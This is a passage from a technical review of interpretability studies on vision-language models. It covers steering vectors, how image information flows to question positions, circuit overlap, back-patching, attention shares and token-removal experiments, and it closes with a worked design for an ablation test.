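Some of the reading scores are also less impressive than they look. Reading with word embeddings gave the object name the model chose for 51.8 per cent of objects, but always guessing the model's most common answer would have matched for 62.6 per cent.

The method reads the answer to a question, so it gives a misleading result if the model misunderstands the question. The model took "What state is this in?" as a question about geography, and the readout included names such as "Hawaii". When any word was allowed, the top word matched the model's own answer only about a third of the time. Averaging over an object can also hide details that occupy only a few patches. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 93.9 per cent of the time about whether someone had black hair, but the best linear method was right only 61.0 per cent of the time.

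### Directions shared by images and text

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both images and text. These models represent images as codes and use the same weights to generate codes and words.

For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, the researchers made 100 pairs of short sentences and 100 pairs of edited images, with the members of each pair differing only in the concept. At each layer, they averaged the differences in activation between pair members to get one vector from text and another from images. They averaged each image's activations over all its positions, but any vector shared by both images in a pair cancels in the subtraction. They then added each vector to the model's activations while it generated text or an image.

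A judge model compared each steered output with an unsteered one. Zeng and colleagues summarised its choices over a range of steering strengths as a score from 0 to 1. They then divided the score of a transferred vector by the score of a vector from the same modality as the output. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84 per cent of the effect that image vectors had on images, and image vectors had 74 per cent of the effect that text vectors had on text. Left versus right was the exception, with almost no transfer in any of the models.

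The ratio can make a weak result look strong. Text vectors appeared to steer images better than image vectors did in Emu3.5 (average ratio 1.10) and Liquid (1.20). But image vectors scored only about 0.44 on images in those models' middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A text vector that also scored 0.44 on images would have a ratio of 1 in Emu3.5 but 0.53 in UniAR.

Image and text activations stayed far apart even where transfer worked. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy images was over ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Yet for five of the eight concepts, the text and image vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.14 and 0.60, while random directions stayed within 0.03 of zero. The researchers subtracted the overall mean before comparing activations, because unrelated activations from different modalities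 otherwise had a similarity of about 0.65.

These models can thus use the same direction for happiness in images and text without placing happy images near happy sentences. The result may not apply to spliced models such as LLaVA, which never learn to produce image codes. Zeng and colleagues also added the vectors to content the model was generating, not to a photograph in the prompt. In the spliced models LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3, concept vectors built from text did not work at image positions.

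### Controls for a readout

When a method returns "dog" at an image position, a reader should first check how well it works on text at the same layer, where the researcher knows the word. If the method can't recover "dog" from a text position at layer 4, its failure at an image position in that layer is no evidence about images. The equivalent check for steering is to test image-derived directions on images and report the raw scores along with any ratio.

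Some words also score highly on every image, so the score for "dog" has to be compared with its average on unrelated images. The LessWrong post's author had to subtract these averages to read any words from CLIP's own layers.

Vector length doesn't affect the ranking of words by cosine similarity at a single position, but it matters when researchers average vectors across positions or edit them. At LLaVA-1.5's input, a vector of length 1 is 93 per cent as long as an average text embedding but only 2.5 per cent as long as an average image vector. A text-derived direction could therefore seem useless at image positions just because the edit was too small. Researchers should scale each edit to the activation it changes and compare it with a random vector of the same length.

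Shrinking the image vectors to match text affects how the model processes them. When Fan and colleagues scaled them to a hundredth of their length, the layers changed the vectors much more, and the model did worse at image understanding.

The prompt should not contain the target word before the image. In a model with a causal mask, putting the image first prevents the prompt from leaking into the image positions. If the image has to come later, the researcher can keep the prompt fixed and change only the image, so that any leak from the prompt is present in both conditions.

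Finally, showing that the model uses the information a method reads requires a causal test. The test should edit only the image positions and leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged. De Senneville and colleagues tested the second condition by setting the strength of each method's edits so that they changed the intended answer 40 per cent of the time. At those strengths, their directions changed the model's name for the object in 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.8 per cent for directions from trained linear probes.

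Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether LatentLens readings affect the model's behaviour. One test would replace each image activation with its closest stored text activation, scaled to the same length, and measure how many answers stay the same. A second run could repeat this with the matches for a different image. If the answers stayed the same only with the right matches, the readings would capture something the model uses.

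## Tracing how image information reaches an answer

Image content spreads to text positions. In every layer, later positions can copy information from earlier ones, so the position of the word "dog" in a question may hold the colour of the dog in the picture. A method that reads only image positions misses this copy, and deleting the image positions in a late layer doesn't remove it.

### From the image to the question

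Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), traced this movement in four LLaVA models. They blocked attention between chosen pairs of positions, in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed:

$$\text{change}=\frac{p_{\text{blocked}}-p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a change of −25 per cent. The test used six types of question about photographs, and the image always came before the question.

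The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 40 layers, and its question positions took in image information in two stages. Blocking them from the image in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability of the answer by about 60 per cent on average. Blocking them around layer 10 lowered it by about 21 per cent in four of the six question types, and by less in the other two.

The researchers then divided the patches into those that overlapped the objects in the question and those that didn't. Blocking the patches outside the objects caused most of the early drop, and blocking the objects' patches caused most of the later one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general information about the picture reaches the question's positions before the relevant details do. The early result is hard to interpret, because the rest of the picture usually covers far more patches than the objects do, and blocking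 more positions removes more information. The later result doesn't have this problem, since the smaller group had the larger effect.

The last position then took information from the question. Blocking that link in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent, depending on the question type. Blocking the last position's access to the image had little effect, except for a slight drop on open questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

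These results suggest a single route, from the image to the question to the last position. But a small drop after blocking a link doesn't prove that the model doesn't normally use that link, because another route may have replaced it.

### Routes that depend on the task

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested which route a model normally uses. They used pairs of images with different answers to the same question, such as a circle and a star for "What is the shape of the object in the image?" They ran the model on one image and replaced the activations at the question's positions, in every layer, with those from a run on the other image. The image positions and the question's positions then held different answers.

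The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B gave the answer held at the question's positions. In all other cases, it gave the answer held at the image positions.

| Task | Drawings of coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0.0% | 89.9% |

The model answered questions about relations using information that the question's positions had copied from the image. To name an object, it used the image positions, not the copy. When it was asked for an object's location, which of the two it used depended on the pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because photographs contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the right one.

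The pattern was the same in Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and similar in InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed in that it located objects through the question's positions even in the simple drawings.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt can also change the route. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it caused the question's positions to influence object naming, whereas paraphrasing the question did not. This may help explain why the earlier study found that nearly all image information passed through the question, since three of its six question types included the possible answers.

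The question's positions can hold a copy of the object's identity even when the model normally reads it from the image. Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question's activations from a normal run, and it still named the object correctly for 81.9 per cent of photographs and every drawing. Blocking the last position from the image did no harm to object naming because the model could fall back on this copy.

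Blocking a link tests whether a model can do without it, whereas patching with a conflicting answer tests which source the model follows when both are available. This difference matters for any claim about how a model "uses" an image.

The evidence for a direct route is incomplete because the researchers never patched markers or chat-template tokens. Some of the content they describe as direct could pass through those positions. In Chameleon, for example, the end-of-image token carries much of the image's content. A stricter test would patch every position between the image and the last position.

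The other gap is in the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking the question's positions from attending to the image cut the model's accuracy at naming shapes from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as with no picture. Yet the patching results suggested that this model also names objects by the direct route. Perhaps the last position can retrieve the right content only after the question's positions have received information from the image, or perhaps the model fails because it was never trained with such a mask.

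A text position can hold an object's identity, so whether a position came from the image or the text doesn't determine what information it holds. Whether that information affects the answer depends on the task, the picture and the prompt.

### Different components for images and text

If text positions end up holding image content, the model might process that content with the same components it uses for text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote an image version and a text version of five tasks. In one task, the model counts bananas in either an AI-generated picture or a list of words.

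For each task and format, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that can do the task almost alone. They scored each component by estimating how much the answer would change if its activation were replaced with one from a prompt with a different answer. Testing every component separately would take too many runs, so they approximated the effect using derivatives. They then added components, starting with the highest-scoring, until the circuit preserved over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer while all other components held activations from the other prompt.

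The circuits contained 7 per cent of the model's components on average for text and 15 per cent for images. To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. They then corrected this overlap $o$ for the overlap $r$ between random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\text{corrected overlap}=\frac{o-r}{1-r}$$

The corrected overlap is 0 per cent at chance and 100 per cent for identical circuits. It averaged 18 per cent overall. It was close to zero at the positions holding the image or its text equivalent, 12 per cent at the question's positions, and 38 per cent at the last position.

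The image and text circuits share few components at the question's positions, which is surprising because the question is almost the same in both formats. Different components can do the same job, though. When the researchers swapped the parts of the two circuits that handle the question, or the parts at the last position, both circuits still worked well. But swapping the parts that handle the image and its text equivalent did no better than inserting random components.

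This redundancy makes the overlap hard to interpret. If several sets of components can process a question, two circuits for the same format might also differ. Comparing circuits found from separate halves of the image prompts would show how much overlap to expect when the format is the same.

### Moving late image activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image activations become more similar to those of the equivalent text in later layers. By then, much of the image information used at later positions in the sequence has already reached them. To make the more text-like activations available sooner, they ran the model once and recorded the image activations in up to five neighbouring late layers. They then ran it again and inserted these activations at the image positions in earlier layers. For counting in Gemma-3-12B, for example, they copied activations from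 around layer 36 to around layer 5.

This method, called back-patching, raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32 per cent of the gap between image and text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene, while Qwen2-VL gained only 0.3 points on recalling facts about people and landmarks. Without that Pixtral result, the average gain across the other 14 combinations of model and task would be about 3.7 points.

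Some of the gain may come from selection, because the researchers tried many source layers, target layers and window sizes, then reported the best setting for each model and task. In a 28-layer model, their procedure gives nearly 600 settings. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard benchmark, the best settings raised scores by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

Back-patching also gives the image activations extra processing, which could improve accuracy even if they don't become more like text. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, and the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases. But text had less room to improve. For example, Qwen2-VL already scored 99.2 per cent on arithmetic in text, compared with 67.6 per cent on images of the same calculations. Repeating the procedure almost always lowered accuracy, which is better evidence against the extra-processing explanation.

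### What attention shares hide

Many studies estimate a model's reliance on the image by adding up the attention that goes to image positions. Suppose the last position gives 0.3 of its attention to 576 image positions and 0.7 to 40 text positions. The totals suggest that text gets a little over twice as much attention, but the average for each position is very different:

$$\frac{0.7/40}{0.3/576}\approx\frac{0.0175}{0.00052}\approx 34$$

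On average, each text position gets about 34 times as much attention as each image position. Neither this ratio nor the image's total share of attention, 0.3, measures how much the model relies on the image. The 0.3 could be spread over hundreds of patches of irrelevant sky, or almost all of it could go to one patch that determines the answer.

Attention weights also don't measure how much information moves. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, more than the 0.03 from a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 0.1. If the source is a text position, the information it passes on may have come from the image in an earlier layer.

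Sink tokens distort the shares further. In one example from *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026), the first token of the prompt drew about 30 per cent of the attention in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. If the image also drew 30 per cent, its share would be 43 per cent with the sink excluded. Blocking the first token throughout generation didn't harm the answers, and the model's accuracy at naming a fruit in a picture rose from 64.9 to 71.1 per cent.

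Gupta and colleagues gave four models a picture of a fruit along with an unrelated maths puzzle as text. The models had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle in one reply. Attention to the image rose just before a model wrote the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle rose just before it wrote the numerical answer. When the instructions reversed the order of the tasks, attention rose for the puzzle first and then for the image.

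To find out whether the peaks mattered, the researchers blocked attention to the image in every layer and head. They either blocked only the position that was producing the next word, or blocked every position after the image so that none could pass on a copy. The table shows accuracy at naming the fruit:

| Attention to the image | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
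|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Current position blocked at the fruit's name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| All later positions blocked at the fruit's name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| All later positions blocked during "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

In the two 7-billion-parameter models, blocking all later positions lowered performance by about 18 points more than blocking the current one did. Those models had apparently copied some information about the fruit's identity to other positions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed no such difference.

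The smallest model did better with the stronger block because with the weaker one it more often denied that there was a fruit or named something from the puzzle. With the image blocked, 50 to 60 per cent of its replies contained words from the puzzle, such as "money" in place of a fruit. Models also give some correct answers under every block because they guess common fruits such as bananas.

These losses are much larger than those Salazar and colleagues found when they blocked the last position from the image. The two studies used different models and scored answers differently. Salazar and colleagues considered only valid answers for open-ended prompts, so a model that would have written something irrelevant could still score as correct.

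In a harder task, the model is given a photograph and a caption that describes a different spatial relation, and must state both relations. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in 21.3 per cent of cases. Gupta and colleagues raised the score to 49.8 per cent by increasing attention to the image just as the model began to state the relation in the photograph, and to the caption just as it began to state the relation in the text. Increasing attention to the image throughout lowered the score to 8.6 per cent, so more attention to the image does not always help, even when a model makes mistakes about the image.

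### Removing the image partway through

If later positions copy what they need, the model might not need the image positions after a certain layer. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL by removing all image positions after a chosen layer and keeping the text positions. Removing them fairly early did little harm to one-token multiple-choice answers. It harmed captions much more, and their quality came close to normal only when the image positions were kept until late layers.

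A caption needs many details, and the model selects which to mention as it generates the text. For each new word, it can draw on the image in the layers before the cut but not in those after it. A one-word answer may need only one fact, which the question's positions can collect early.

Ghosh and colleagues also combined text activations from one layer with image activations from an earlier layer and let the model continue. The captions kept almost the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. They conclude that image activations change little in function after an early stage. But if the text positions have already copied the important content, replacing the image activations would have little effect, however much those activations had changed.

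For the same reason, the result doesn't contradict the gains from back-patching. Back-patching changes the image activations before later positions have read them, while this test often changes them afterwards.

Removal can also happen while the model writes its answer. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) studied eight models on problems that need long answers. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens, mainly in the intermediate layers, then declined as attention to the model's own words increased.

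Part of that decline occurs because each generated token adds another position to share the attention. Suppose a prompt has 640 positions, 576 of them from the image, and a model attends equally to every position. The image gets 90 per cent of the attention at first, but only 35 per cent after 1,000 generated tokens.

In their removal experiments, which don't depend on attention shares, Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the stored keys and values of every image position at a chosen step, so no later word could attend to the image. The other positions kept their original indices, so the deletion didn't change the distances between words. They could remove up to 59 per cent of the prompt's tokens during generation with a very small loss in accuracy. Removing the image from the final layers instead saved up to 11 per cent of tokens across all layers, again with a very small loss.

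Late removal proves only that the model can finish without reading the image positions again, and the rest of the answer may still depend on the image. The positions of the question and of the words already written keep whatever image information they copied. The written words may also state image content directly. If the model has written "the base of the triangle is 6", it no longer needs the image to find that number.

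To measure how much content the model has copied, researchers need to compare late removal with a run without an image. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answers 85.1 per cent of questions about spatial relations in photographs, but only 26.4 per cent with a black image. If accuracy stayed at 85.1 per cent after removal at some layer, the 58.7-point difference would depend on information the model had copied out of the image positions by that layer.

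Another comparison could separate image information held in the activations at text positions from information already written in the answer. Researchers could stop the model partway through its answer, remove the image, and let the model continue under two conditions. In the first, the text positions would keep their activations. In the second, the model would reprocess the question and its partial answer without the image. If the model could continue the answer correctly only in the first condition, the text positions would have been carrying image content that the model hadn't put into words.

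### Positions that are neither image nor text

Some recent models add a third kind of position. While working on an answer, they generate a series of vectors that don't correspond to words, then keep those vectors in the sequence as they continue generating text. Developers call these vectors continuous thought tokens and hope they let a model work with shapes or distances that are hard to describe in words. The vectors don't come from an image or the embedding table, so a study that labels every position as image or text will misclassify them.

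In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) tested whether models use what these vectors contain. They trained LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer questions about which parts of a scene are closer. Before answering, each model predicted a set of vectors representing a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. Markers before and after the set stayed in the sequence.

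At test time, the researchers replaced the predicted vectors with alternatives such as zeros, random vectors with the same statistical distribution, and repeated copies of the first vector, while keeping the image, the prompt and the number of positions the same. These replacements did little or no harm in many of the setups. Inserting the correct depth vectors brought only marginal gains in some cases. The researchers applied the test to three existing systems and found the same gap between having such vectors and using their content.

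The extra positions may still help. Replacing a vector at the input doesn't stop later layers from using that position. A zero vector in LLaVA shows why. If the vector entering the first layer is zero, its query is zero as well, because the language model adds no constant when it computes queries. Every earlier position then gets the same score, and for $n$ available positions with value vectors $v_j$ the head returns

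$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

After one layer, the zeroed position contains an average of information from the image and the text, and later layers can process that average further. The replacement test shows that the predicted content adds little, but only blocking attention to these positions would show whether the model needs them.

A model can learn that a span between two markers comes before the answer without using the vectors in that span as a depth map. A gain in accuracy from adding "visual thoughts" therefore doesn't show that the model uses them as visual information.

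### Working through an ablation

Grounding means that an answer depends on what the image shows. A typical claim is that a model calls a dog brown because of the image positions that cover the dog. Testing this requires removing the information about the dog without disturbing anything else.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced the vectors at an object's positions with an average image vector, then prompted the models to draw a box around the object or list the objects in the image. They used only cases in which the models stopped naming the object once it had been edited out of the image, which makes it less likely that the models were inferring the object from the background.

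| Positions replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | InternVL3.5-8B, locating | InternVL3.5-8B, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Object and a border one position wide | 0.7% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 23.7% |
| Random 16% of positions | 33.7% | 56.4% | 70.5% | 83.0% |

The object covered about 8 per cent of positions in LLaVA and 10 to 13 per cent in InternVL. Replacing more positions than that at random had very little effect, so the loss depended on which positions the researchers replaced, not how many. Replacing the object and the positions bordering it caused further losses, probably because the vision encoder had spread some of the object's content to neighbouring patches.

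The random control is slightly too weak. It replaces scattered patches, which usually have intact neighbours with similar content, whereas the object is one connected region. A better control would replace a connected region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture.

The order of the image vectors also matters for some questions. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled them all, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for locating objects fell from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent, while its score for naming objects rose from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent. An ablation that deletes positions and renumbers the rest could therefore damage answers about location even if it removed no relevant content.

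An average vector also has a drawback, because it doesn't come from any real patch and is the same at every replaced position. Vectors from another picture avoid this. To test the claim about the brown dog, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Find a second photograph with a white dog in the same part of the frame. Put the image before the question, and check that the model gives the right colour for both photographs.
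2. Before the first layer, replace the vectors at the brown dog's positions, plus a narrow border, with the vectors from the same positions in the second photograph. Keep the markers, position indices, mask and all other vectors.
3. Repeat the replacement with a connected block of the same size that doesn't touch the dog, and with the same number of random image positions.
4. Repeat it at the dog's positions with vectors from a third photograph, which shows a different brown dog.

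If the claim is right, the answer should change to "white" in step 2 and stay "brown" in steps 3 and 4. A change in step 4 would suggest that the edit itself disturbs the model. In Qwen3-VL, the researcher must also replace the image features that DeepStack adds in the first three layers, because the original features would reintroduce information about the brown dog.

Step 2 changes the dog before the language model has copied anything, so every later copy changes too. It tests whether the answer depends on the dog's patches, but not which positions hold the colour when the model reads it. For that, the researcher can save the activations from the original and edited runs at a middle layer, say layer 15, and combine them:

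| Dog's positions at layer 15 | All other positions at layer 15 | Answer if the model uses copies | Answer if it still reads the dog's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Brown | Brown |
| Edited | Original | Brown | White |
| Original | Edited | White | Brown |
| Edited | Edited | White | White |

"All other positions" must include the rest of the image, the markers, the question, the chat-template tokens and the last position, since any of them could hold a copy of the colour. In the two middle rows, the sources conflict but both are still present, so the results show which one the model follows without forcing it onto a fallback route. Repeating the test at several layers would show when the colour leaves the dog's positions, and replacing one group of the other positions at a time would show where it goes.

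A separate run can test whether the copies are enough. The researcher would leave the activations as they were in the original run and block every other position from attending to the dog's positions after layer 15. If the model still answers "brown", it can answer from the copies alone, even if the table shows that it normally reads the dog's positions directly.

Across many pairs of photographs, the researcher should count changes to "white" separately from changes to any other answer. If the model answers "white", it has used the inserted content, but an answer such as "a cat" may only mean that the edit damaged its processing.
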